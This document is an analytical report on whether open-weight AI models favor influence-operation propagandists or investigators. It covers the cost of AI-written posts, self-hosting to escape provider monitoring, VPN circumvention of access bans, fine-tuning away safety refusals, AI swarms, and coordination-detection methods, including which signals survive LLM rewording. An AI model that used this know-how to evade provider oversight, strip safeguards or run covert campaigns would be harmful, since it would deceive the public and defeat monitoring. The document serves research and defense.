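# Open AI models in influence operations: do they help propagandists or investigators more?

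## Influence operations, the people who track them, and models anyone can run

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, commercial contractors and occasionally individuals run them. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg whose staff posed online as Americans in the years around the 2016 US election. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines such operations as efforts to influence public debate or political decisions that "rely in part or in whole on covert activity".

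Influence operations are distinguished by secrecy, not falsehood. Misinformation is false information, whatever the person spreading it believes, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. An influence operation may contain neither. When Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, the emails it leaked were real. Platforms therefore write their rules around conduct. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers its action against what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which networks of accounts and pages work together under false identities to mislead people, regardless of what they post. One Russian network that Meta removed had been promoting genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy. Meta also removed a network, traced to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, that argued for supporting Ukraine's military.

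A ministry that argues its case under its own name is doing open advocacy rather than running an influence operation, however slanted the case. States tend to use both methods at once, though. Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* gives the example of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which the US government accused of covert influence work alongside its open programming. To estimate the mix, the European Union's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), mapped some 3,000 of the channels that turned up most often in the incidents it recorded in 2025. States openly ran or controlled 9.5% of them, another 4.5% had links to a state, and the remaining 86% were "state-aligned", with no operator established. That last group could presumably include some people who sincerely agree with Moscow. Investigators have not finished attribution, which means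 establishing who runs a campaign, for most of what they study.

### The stages of a campaign and who can see them

Investigators often describe a campaign as a "kill chain", a term from network security for the steps an attacker must complete. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, list ten: acquiring assets, disguising them, gathering information, planning, testing a platform's defenses, evading detection, indiscriminate posting, targeted engagement, compromising other people's accounts, and surviving a takedown. Few operations go through all ten. The model is attractive because a defender needs to break only one link, as *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) puts it, but that is a little optimistic. Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian campaign Meta tracks, disappeared from Meta's services in late January 2026 and returned in March with a new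 target country.

None of the ten phases covers writing text, presumably because in early 2023 hardly anyone outside an operation could observe it. A question about language models requires a writing phase, but the other phases can be broader. This report therefore uses five phases, which are planning, writing, building accounts and sites, distribution, and measuring results.

Planning for influence operations used to leave traces mainly where police and intelligence services could reach them, in encrypted chats and bank records, but now it also leaves them in conversations with chatbots. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses. Users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* asked for help polishing work reports and for code to automate logins on several social networks.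 When a model is hosted, meaning that users reach it over the internet, the company behind it can read these exchanges. Provider visibility is what an AI company can learn this way.

At the writing stage, the provider sees little beyond what its own model wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian campaign whose operators had built a supposed think tank in Israel, the International Burke Institute, with an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. ChatGPT wrote the social media posts that advertised the institute, but not the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, crediting one on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. Another article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", a mangled version of "traffic-light coalition"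 that points to a Slavic original. A reader with the right languages could have caught that without seeing any prompts. Operators may also spread the work over several companies' models, as a Chinese operator did in a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

Accounts and websites need phone numbers, internet addresses, domain names and hosting, and the suppliers keep records. Platforms see the devices and addresses behind an account. Hosting companies and domain registrars see who pays, at least when the customer gave a real name. Outsiders can look up when someone registered a domain and which sites share a server. In 2025, according to the EEAS, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network behind 49 million fake accounts. Operators do take precautions. For example, one Iranian network that posed as American activists connected only through US and Canadian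 internet addresses.

Social media companies see most at the distribution stage. Meta could tell that the people behind the Burke Institute had paid for advertisements in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, and that another Russian network had renamed a batch of dormant pages at once before targeting the Hungarian election. Every network in Meta's report used generative AI in some form, if only for profile pictures, and Meta says it found them through behavior, technical traces and links between accounts. This is good evidence that AI-written text alone does not hide a network, though it covers only the networks Meta caught.

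Outside investigators see only public posts, but they can follow them across platforms. They include academics, journalists, private research firms and state agencies such as VIGINUM, the French government service for protection against foreign digital interference. One of their main tools is the coordination network, a graph linking accounts that behave more alike than chance would produce. How much they find depends on what data the platforms release. Of the roughly 43,000 posts and other items that the EEAS collected in 2025, 88% came from X, partly because, according to the EEAS, its data is easier to access. The EEAS found AI in 147 of 540 incidents (27%), up from 41 incidents the year before, but outside observers will miss some AI use that a platform or a provider can see.

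Investigators do best when they share information. Meta found the part of the Burke Institute network on its platforms, 24 accounts and pages, after OpenAI passed on information from an investigation that began with requests to a chatbot.

### Measuring results: the Breakout Scale

Operators want to know whether their work succeeds. A Russian network that promoted the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev to Americans also ran surveys on whether Americans liked him. One of the Burke operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian summaries of posts from a set of Telegram channels. Investigators have a harder time, since they rarely know what a campaign was for and cannot poll its audience before and after. Nimmo proposed measuring how far a message travels from where the operators planted it, which investigators can observe. He calls a jump to a new community a breakout, and his scale has six categories.

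| Category | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A 2017 burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters, which died within hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese spam network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter that drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, several breakouts | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press reported it |
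| Four | Mainstream media repeat the message | Endless Mayfly, an Iranian operation whose false story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly carried |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim, promoted earlier by the Russian outlet Sputnik, that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 Democratic Party leak, after which senior officials resigned |

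A category describes a campaign at one moment, and a campaign's category can rise or fall. The Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in 2016, but by late 2019 it was back on a single platform with limited breakout. A high category also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. In May 2016 the agency called two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms, which puts the episode in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to that side's rally, about 60 came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt.

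OpenAI uses the scale for its own cases. It put the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three and "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that worked through a front research center, in Category Five. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first case OpenAI had rated that high. Much of what the center published was apparently not AI text. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees, who seem not to have known whom they worked for, did the research themselves.

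The scale suits campaigns that want to go viral, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticizes it for handling other campaigns badly. A campaign that won over a few dozen officials through private messages could succeed completely and still be rated Category One. Reach also doesn't show whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, which DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats as an open question even where AI has made campaigns bigger and better written.

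### Hosted, open-weight and self-hosted models

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly small program that uses them to predict text. With a hosted model, the file stays on the company's computers. Users send requests and get answers, and the company can log the requests, refuse them, or close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations, scams and hacking on the company's service between December 2025 and August 2026, which the company could see because the traffic passed through its systems. Users can sometimes get around these controls. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Burke operators got in through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

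An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models and Alibaba with Qwen. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, and it is self-hosted if it runs on machines the user controls. Many people instead use open-weight models through a cloud service, which can in principle see their requests just as OpenAI can.

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) puts the useful model size for influence work at 13 to 30 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. According to the same paper, running a model locally frees a propagandist from depending on anyone else's infrastructure and lowers the risk of being detected or losing the service.

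Anyone who has a model's file can also change the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, to alter its style, its skills or which requests it refuses. Retraining every parameter of a large model is expensive, so most people use shortcuts. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, thin matrix and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. The correction is saved as a small add-on file called an adapter, and a user can keep several for the same model and switch between them.

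Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's safety work. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but that behavior is encoded in the weights, so anyone who has them can remove it through further training or by editing the weights directly. Hobbyists publish many such "uncensored" models, which rarely refuse anything.

When people run a model on their own computers, no company can log their requests or ban them. They can retrain the model without permission, and it otherwise stays the same, whereas providers update and retire hosted models on their own schedule. The developer also cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is the best-documented case of a campaign running its own model. Investigators get the same freedoms. They can analyze confidential material without sending it to a company, repeat an analysis a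 year later on an identical model, and train a model on propaganda that a hosted service might refuse to process.

Self-hosting a model prevents the AI provider from observing an operation but doesn't affect other observers. If the Burke operators had run their own model, OpenAI would have had nothing to pass to Meta, but investigators could still have found the copied articles, the advertising payments and the "Svetofor coalition". To judge whether a machine wrote the posts, they would have had to rely on machine-text detectors, which estimate this from the text.

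A fair test has to compare open models with hosted ones at each stage of a campaign. Comparing them with no AI at all would credit open models with everything that ChatGPT already offers. For planning and writing, the test should compare what an operator gains by leaving a hosted service, such as lower costs, a model that refuses less and more persuasive text, with the leads investigators lose without the service's logs. For accounts and distribution, it should measure whether a campaign with its own tuned model is harder to detect by its behavior, and whether investigators with their own tuned models detect more campaigns.

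## The arguments over who gains from open models

Researchers developed most of the arguments about language models and propaganda before they had many real campaigns to test them on. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) draws on a workshop of 30 experts that OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University held in October 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. It uses a framework from the disinformation researcher Camille François, who divides a campaign into actors, behavior and content.

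"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" (2023) predicted that cheap text would bring in people who previously couldn't afford a campaign and help firms that sell propaganda to clients. It gave one small existing example, a researcher who had fine-tuned a downloadable model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. It also predicted bigger campaigns, more testing of messages on one platform before spreading them to others, and new tactics such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time.

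Some researchers expected language models to leave fewer giveaways in the content of influence operations. Investigators often catch campaigns because accounts paste identical text or staff take shortcuts. An editor at another publication noticed that the invented journalists at Inside Syria Media Center, a news site run by Russian military intelligence, were plagiarizing each other. A later Russian operation hired real freelancers instead, and some of them investigated their employer and exposed it. A language model could have written the articles in both cases. But operators don't always use the tools they have, as when the people behind the Burke Institute copied most of their articles despite having ChatGPT.

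Openness matters mainly for the defenses that Goldstein and colleagues considered. A provider can screen its customers, cap how much each one generates, or store its model's outputs so that a platform can ask whether a suspicious post came from the model. These measures achieve little if propagandists can get a good enough model elsewhere, and each provider has a commercial reason to be less strict than its competitors. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that restrictions could hinder propagandists somewhat as long as hosted models stayed well ahead of open ones.

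### What a post costs

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Musser, who also co-wrote the report, then estimated and compared the costs of writing short posts by hand, with a monitored hosted model, and with an open model.

Suppose a propagandist pays writers w dollars an hour and a post takes t_w hours to write. Each post then costs w·t_w. With a language model, the same employee reads machine drafts and throws out the bad ones. Generating a draft costs c, and reading it takes t_r hours. If a share p of the drafts is usable, the employee goes through 1/p drafts on average for every post that goes out, so a usable post costs (c + w·t_r)/p. The language model is cheaper whenever

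p > (c + w·t_r) / (w·t_w)

If a worker earns $10 an hour and takes four minutes to write a post, each handwritten post costs 66.7 cents. If the same worker takes one minute to review a draft that costs a tenth of a cent to generate, each draft costs 16.8 cents, nearly all of it for the reviewer's time. The language model therefore saves money once about 25% of its drafts are usable. At 75%, a post costs 22.4 cents, a saving of two thirds. Because generation costs so little, the threshold is roughly reviewing time divided by writing time, so a troll farm that pays a quarter as much would face almost the same threshold.

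Musser had only limited evidence for these quantities. Job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and a similar outfit, Cyber Front Z, suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser assumed that reviewing is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing, a range taken from studies of programmers who use AI assistants. Across 10,000 random combinations from these ranges, a model broke even when an average of 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. At 75% usable drafts, the average saving was 67%, or about $3 million over a campaign of ten million tweets, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few campaigns are that large. In the data Twitter released for 2018 to 2021, Musser found that actors linked to only three countries (Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey) passed ten million tweets.

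Even in 2023 the 25% threshold was easy to meet. Musser cites an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for 18 propaganda articles and rejected only two for missing the point.

The calculation so far treats all language models alike, but a hosted model has an extra cost because the provider may notice the operation and close the account. If each draft has a probability λ of triggering a ban, and a ban costs P, a usable post from a hosted model costs (c + w·t_r + λP)/p. A self-hosted model has no λP, but it has a setup cost, F, spread over the whole campaign. Musser assumed that a banned propagandist loses between half an hour and two hours of work opening a new account, and that fine-tuning an open model to a useful standard costs $600. The table adds these costs to the example above, assuming one ban per thousand drafts and a loss of 75 minutes' work, worth $12.50,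 per ban.

| Method | Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | Cost of one million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | n/a | 66.7 cents | $667,000 |
| Hosted model, no bans | 75% | 22.4 cents | $224,000 |
| Hosted model, one ban per 1,000 drafts | 75% | 24.0 cents | $240,000 |
| Self-hosted model, equally good | 75% | 22.4 cents | $224,000, including $600 for setup |
| Self-hosted model, slightly worse | 70% | 24.0 cents | $240,000, including $600 for setup |

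Using any language model saves over $400,000. Switching from the monitored hosted model to an equally good self-hosted one saves another $16,000, but switching to a slightly worse one saves nothing. By these estimates, openness hardly affects the cost of writing.

The result changes if providers get better at catching propagandists. In the example, a provider that banned an account about every 38 drafts would make its model more expensive to use than writing by hand. Musser estimates that this requires a detection rate of about 4% per output, with an interval from 0.9% to 12%. If no open model existed, such a provider could cancel the whole saving. When one is available, the propagandist can switch to it, so monitoring can add no more to the campaign's cost than the difference in quality between the two models. For an open model 90% as good as the hosted one, Musser estimates that the best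 possible monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million tweets. (The paper also gives $740,000 for a 70% model against a 75% one, but its formula yields only about $100,000.) Open models are therefore worth most to propagandists when hosted services are well policed.

Setup costs matter for small campaigns. In the example, fine-tuning an equally good open model pays for itself after 36,000 posts. Musser assumes lower wages and puts the break-even point at about 130,000 outputs in one part of the paper and 250,000 in another. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million would make sense only beyond roughly 410 million outputs, so Musser doubts that states will train secret propaganda models when they can adapt free ones.

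Musser's estimate of what a ban costs, an hour or two of lost work, is reasonable only if the provider does nothing more than close the account. OpenAI also passed what it had learned about the Burke Institute to Meta, which then removed accounts and pages. Musser acknowledges that a network of fake accounts often costs more than the text it posts. Suppose one ban in ten leads a platform to remove a network that cost $50,000 to build. The expected cost of a ban is then about $5,000 instead of $12.50, and a single ban per 15,000 drafts is enough to make the hosted model more expensive than writing by hand. On this view, propagandists should care much more about what a provider can see than about the price of text.

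Propagandists may not behave that way. Musser suspects that many settle for whatever is easy. Analysts in the 2010s predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes, but these took years to become common even though the technology existed. Many Chinese posts come from salaried officials whose departments may have no reason to cut staff. In April 2023, someone found Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, evidently without anyone having read it.

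### The case that open models favor propagandists

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, argues that operators who value deniability will accept somewhat worse text so that they can run a small model themselves in secret. He also used a small model to grade the drafts of other small models. If that works well enough, operators no longer need the human reviewer, who accounts for nearly all of the cost in the calculation above, and a post costs a fraction of a cent. Olejnik concludes that defenders should stop trying to restrict access to models and focus on detecting campaigns and disrupting the accounts and servers behind them.

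Secrecy is a sensible reason for operators to run models on their own machines, but they have not consistently done so. In 2025 Olejnik wrote that nobody had confirmed a significant state operation using hosted models. By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed Dark Clark, whose Russian operators used ChatGPT, and DiResta had reported that Iranian state propagandists had been using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. These cases show that some operators accept the risk of exposure, or underestimate it. They don't show how many others had already moved to their own machines, because AI companies see only their own customers.

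An open model may also refuse fewer requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks it received. The test did not cover propaganda, but it suggests that some operators wouldn't need to look for an uncensored version.

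*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious threat than cheap posts. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms. The paper compares swarms with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. One percent of users saw 70% of that campaign's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this was partly because human operators were too slow and too expensive to run many experiments and learn from them. A swarm could try out thousands of messages, keep the ones that work, and stay in a community for months.

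They worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so many apparently independent voices could shift opinion where one good argument would not. A swarm of accounts that write differently and post at different times would also be harder to find with methods that look for accounts behaving alike.

Openness is a minor part of their case. They mention in a single sentence that open-source releases lower the barriers to access. Someone could in principle run a swarm on a hosted model, but thousands of characters posting around the clock would generate a lot of traffic that the provider could notice, so a swarm is probably the kind of campaign that would benefit most from self-hosting. They say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms rank posts and whether they police fake accounts. They expect detection to make swarms more expensive and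 easier to discover, but not to stop them outright.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that defenders couldn't just run swarms of their own, because outrage spreads better than careful argument and because people who object to deception can't consistently use fake identities to fight it. This is a reason to expect propagandists to have an advantage even when both sides have the same models.

### The case that text was never the bottleneck

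Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, because misinformation was already cheap to produce and supply already exceeded demand. Most internet users see very little of it. A small, very active minority consumes most of it, and these people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. They already have plenty of material. If attention is limited and demand is already satisfied, extra supply mostly goes unread.

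They apply the same reasoning to quality and personalization. Better false stories would still reach few people, and AI also helps reliable news organizations. Because misinformation is so rare compared with reliable news, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation. Language models also don't make it easier to deliver personalized propaganda to a particular person, and the evidence they review suggests that targeted political messages have small effects. Two of the three, Simon and Altay, later applied the argument to elections in *Generative AI and elections* and reached the same conclusion.

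Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about the limits of human attention is a good answer to the idea that cheap text alone will make campaigns bigger, but it is less complete when applied to influence operations. Their data come mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, as they acknowledge. They also write about misinformation, whereas an influence operation may promote true stories, or target a few dozen officials rather than the public. They set aside chatbots that befriend people before trying to persuade them, as too speculative in 2023. And some propaganda isn't meant for human readers. Schroeder and colleagues point to Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few visitors and poor interfaces. They infer that its main audience is the software that collects training data for language models, which doesn't have the limits of human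 attention.

Musser's result is also compatible with the bottleneck argument, since a propagandist could save two thirds of the writing budget and reach the same number of people as before. Cheaper writing could still increase reach indirectly if the operator spends the savings on better accounts, advertising or front organizations.

### Marginal risk

Open models can help propagandists without making the world much more dangerous, if the propagandists already had good alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "marginal risk" for the extra risk that open models create compared with closed models or older technology. Its six steps for estimating marginal risk are to identify the threat, describe the risk that existed without open models, describe the existing defenses, give evidence of the risk open models add, consider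 how easily defenders could adapt, and state the uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. They judged that Musser's study, the one on disinformation, lacked two steps, an account of existing defenses and evidence of marginal risk. The second criticism seems a little harsh because Musser compares open models directly with monitored hosted ones, though that comparison is calculated from assumed detection rates and Kapoor and colleagues were asking for evidence. The missing defenses are a more serious gap. Platforms remove accounts for how they behave, regardless of who or what wrote the posts, and Musser's cost calculation leaves this out because it stops at the finished text.

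Kapoor and colleagues say that the studies available in early 2024 were too weak to establish an increase in risk, and that the answer could change as models and defenses improve. They don't claim that the risk is low. But nobody can recall the weights after release, so a government that waits for better evidence might get it only after the models are in wide use.

A 2023 executive order required the US Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024. The report's reasoning about marginal risk was similar, and the agency advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being.

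### The case that investigators gain

The properties that make open models attractive to propagandists also make them useful to investigators. An investigator with leaked documents, private messages or personal data about thousands of account holders may have no right to send them to an AI company, but can still analyze them with a self-hosted model.

Open models also make an investigator's analysis easier to repeat. An investigator who accuses a government may have to show a court, a platform or a skeptical journalist that the analysis gives the same result when someone else runs it. Companies sometimes withdraw hosted models. Olejnik gives the examples of several GPT-3-era models that OpenAI retired in January 2024 and a preview of GPT-4.5 that it removed in July 2025. But an investigator can archive an open model with the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers' safety measures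 can rule out research that requires a model to produce toxic text, and that users of an open model can remove those measures.

The most distinctive benefit of open models is that investigators can test suspicious posts against them. If investigators suspect that a campaign uses a particular open model, they can download it, generate thousands of sample posts, and train a machine-text detector on them. They can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each word of a suspicious post, which hosted services often don't let users do in full. With a hosted model, investigators depend on the provider being willing to search its logs, although a match in the logs is much better evidence than a statistical resemblance.

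It's fair to judge investigators' gains, too, by what open models add beyond the alternatives. Many investigators could do the same analysis on a hosted service under a contract that protects their data, so open models add less for a well-funded institute than for a small newsroom. A propagandist can also fine-tune a model privately, so that the version investigators download is no longer the one that wrote the posts. And no model, open or hosted, helps with platforms whose data investigators can't see.

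### How far behind open models are

Musser's calculation and the report by Goldstein and colleagues both treat the difference in quality between open and closed models as important. Estimates of this gap from 2026 range from four to ten months, depending on what they measure. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months from January 2026 on its general index of capability, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

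*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, is less favorable to open models. It found them four to six months behind on benchmarks whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Some of their apparent progress may therefore come from training on material that resembles the public tests.

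These differences matter little for writing propaganda posts. The cost calculation depends on p, the share of usable drafts, and in the example above even a model with a p of only 50% would halve the cost of a post compared with writing it by hand. GPT-3 could write usable propaganda articles in 2020, and a model six months behind the best of late 2026 is far better than GPT-3. Open models have been able to write short political posts for years. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep moving on to harder ones.

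The gap could still matter for harder work. Fluent sentences are not enough for a swarm that must keep thousands of identities consistent, track reactions to its posts and plan its next moves, or for an operator who wants a model to write account-management software or research a target country's politics. The top-ranked open models also generally need a server with many processors, while smaller ones fit on a single graphics card. A government can afford the server, but an individual may have to rent one, in which case a cloud company at least knows who is paying.

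### Four predictions

The arguments lead to predictions that evidence can support or undermine:

- Operators whom AI companies block will move to self-hosted models. The cost calculation and Olejnik's argument from secrecy both point this way. If operators mostly open new accounts or switch to another hosted service, convenience matters more to them than either argument assumes.
- Text from fine-tuned open models will escape machine-text detectors. If instead detectors trained on the original model still recognize its fine-tuned versions, investigators keep much of the advantage that downloadable weights give them.
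- Campaigns that use self-hosted models will reach more people. Schroeder and colleagues give reasons to expect this, and Simon, Altay and Mercier give reasons to doubt it. The right comparison is with similar campaigns that use hosted models, since any increase shared by both would come from AI in general.
- Investigators will be able to identify which open model a campaign used. This is attribution in the narrow sense of tracing a text to a model, and it wouldn't reveal who runs the campaign, since anyone can download the same file.

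## Finding coordinated accounts in platform data

Investigators can test these predictions only on campaigns they have found. Outside the AI companies, they usually find campaigns by watching what accounts do. Using a language model changes what a campaign writes, but not which websites it wants people to visit or which politicians it wants to promote. So how much language models affect detection depends partly on how much investigators rely on wording.

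### From single accounts to groups

Researchers first tried to judge accounts one at a time. The best-known tool, Indiana University's Botometer, compares a Twitter account with accounts that people have labeled as human or automated. It uses more than 1,000 features of the account's profile, posts and contacts, and gives a score from 0 (human-like) to 5 (bot-like).

Checking accounts one at a time for signs of automation works poorly on influence operations. People run many of the accounts, as they did at the Internet Research Agency, so there may be no automation to detect. Behavior that is suspicious in a group can also be ordinary in an individual. For example, Twitter lets people change their usernames, and one person doing so is unremarkable, but Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, saw 23 accounts take the same username within five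 days. They also found six accounts that passed around seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect donations from both sides. They looked up bot scores for the coordinated groups in three of their five case studies, and in two of those three, most of the accounts scored as human.

### Building a coordination network

Pacheco and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, which most later work follows. The method assumes that people who don't know each other act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination.

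Investigators start with a guess about what a campaign would do. If they think it is promoting a website, they look at which links each account shares. Pacheco and colleagues call this kind of evidence a behavioral trace. Other traces include hashtags, reposts, images, wording and posting times. Investigators then exclude accounts with very little activity, such as those that have shared only two links, because they provide too little evidence to judge.

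Next comes a table with a row for every account and a column for every link, in which each cell shows how often that account shared that link. Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing an election and each has shared ten different links once. Accounts A and B have eight links in common. A standard way to compare their rows is cosine similarity,

s = (x_A · x_B) / (|x_A| |x_B|)

where x_A and x_B are the two rows. The top of the fraction counts the shared links, which is 8. Each row has ten ones in it and therefore a length of √10, so the bottom is 10 and the similarity is 0.8. An ordinary pair with one link in common scores 0.1.

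But eight shared links are weak evidence of coordination if many other accounts shared them too. Investigators therefore multiply each cell by a weight that gets smaller as more accounts share the link. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. In the example, a popular link that 500 accounts shared gets a weight of 1.10, and an obscure one that five accounts shared gets 5.30. A, B and C each shared one popular link and nine obscure ones, while D and E, who read a lot of news, each shared eight popular links and two obscure ones.

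| Pair | Links in common | Plain similarity | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 popular, 7 obscure | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| A and C | 1 popular | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| D and E | 8 popular | 0.8 | 0.15 |

The weights hardly affect A and B, but D and E no longer look suspicious.

Investigators then link similar accounts in a network and keep only the strongest links. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% of links in one case study and the top 1% in another. The groups that remain connected are the suspected campaigns. In the simplest version, if A is linked to B and B to F, then A, B and F form one group, even if A and F have nothing in common.

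The last step is to read what the groups post, because the method detects coordination of any kind. Among accounts posting about protests in Hong Kong, Pacheco and colleagues found three groups whose members circulated the same images. One group supported the protests and two opposed them. The largest group they found on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections was 404 accounts that had posted the same hashtags in the same order. The accounts belonged to people using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence.

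### How similar is too similar

A rule such as "keep the top 0.5%" always returns some pairs of accounts, even when nobody is coordinating. With 1,000 accounts there are 499,500 pairs, so the rule keeps about 2,500.

A better cutoff is based on how often a given overlap would happen by chance. Suppose every account picked its ten links at random from the same pool of 100. Two accounts would share one link on average. The probability that they share eight or more is about one in 100 million, so an investigator would not expect even one such pair among 1,000 accounts. The probability that they share four or more is about 0.8%, which would produce roughly 4,100 innocent pairs among those accounts.

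Accounts that post a lot can look similar without coordinating. Two accounts that each use 500 hashtags will typically have a hashtag similarity above 0.9 by chance, while two that each use ten will have a similarity of about 0.2. To account for this, Silva and colleagues shuffle the data so that every account keeps its level of activity and every link or hashtag keeps its popularity, but who shared what becomes random. They then compare each real pair of accounts with 100,000 random pairs to get a p-value, the share of random pairs that are at least as similar. In data on a Cuban operation, they found two pairs that both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of random pairs were that similar for the less active pair, compared with over 90% for the more active pair.

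The size of the group also limits what investigators can find. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, test whether two accounts act on the same items closer together in time than chance would produce, and then ask when a group of k coordinated accounts among n would be visible at all. They measure a group's signal as the average of −ln(p) − 1 over all its pairs, which is zero for independent accounts. Fast algorithms can detect the group once the signal exceeds the smaller of

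√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

To be detectable among 10,000 accounts, a group of 200 needs a signal of about 0.36, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.26 per pair, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. A large group can therefore be detected even if each pair looks almost normal. A group of 50 needs a typical p-value of about 0.05, and a group of ten needs about 1 in 180,000. A campaign with only a few accounts is very hard to detect this way, whether people or AI models write its posts.

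In theory, if a group leaves equally strong and independent traces in M kinds of behavior, combining them lowers the signal needed for detection by a factor of √M. The gain was smaller in the real operations that Iannucci and colleagues studied. Different members did different things, and a typical pair of accounts overlapped in only one or two of the seven kinds of behavior measured.

### When a model rewords every post

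Suppose accounts A and B each wrote ten posts, and eight of A's match B's word for word. A program that looks for identical text gives them a similarity of 0.8. If a language model rewrites every post, that score drops to zero, but if the posts keep the same links, the link similarity stays at 0.8.

| Signal | After a model rewords every post |
|---|---|
| Identical text | Disappears |
| Similar meaning | Weaker, but still visible if a group repeats a message often |
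| Hashtags | Probably remain, because campaigns use them to reach people who follow a topic |
| Links | Remain if the aim is to promote a website |
| Reposts of the same accounts | Unchanged, because a repost contains no new text |
| Images | Unchanged |
| Timing | Unchanged unless the schedule changes too |

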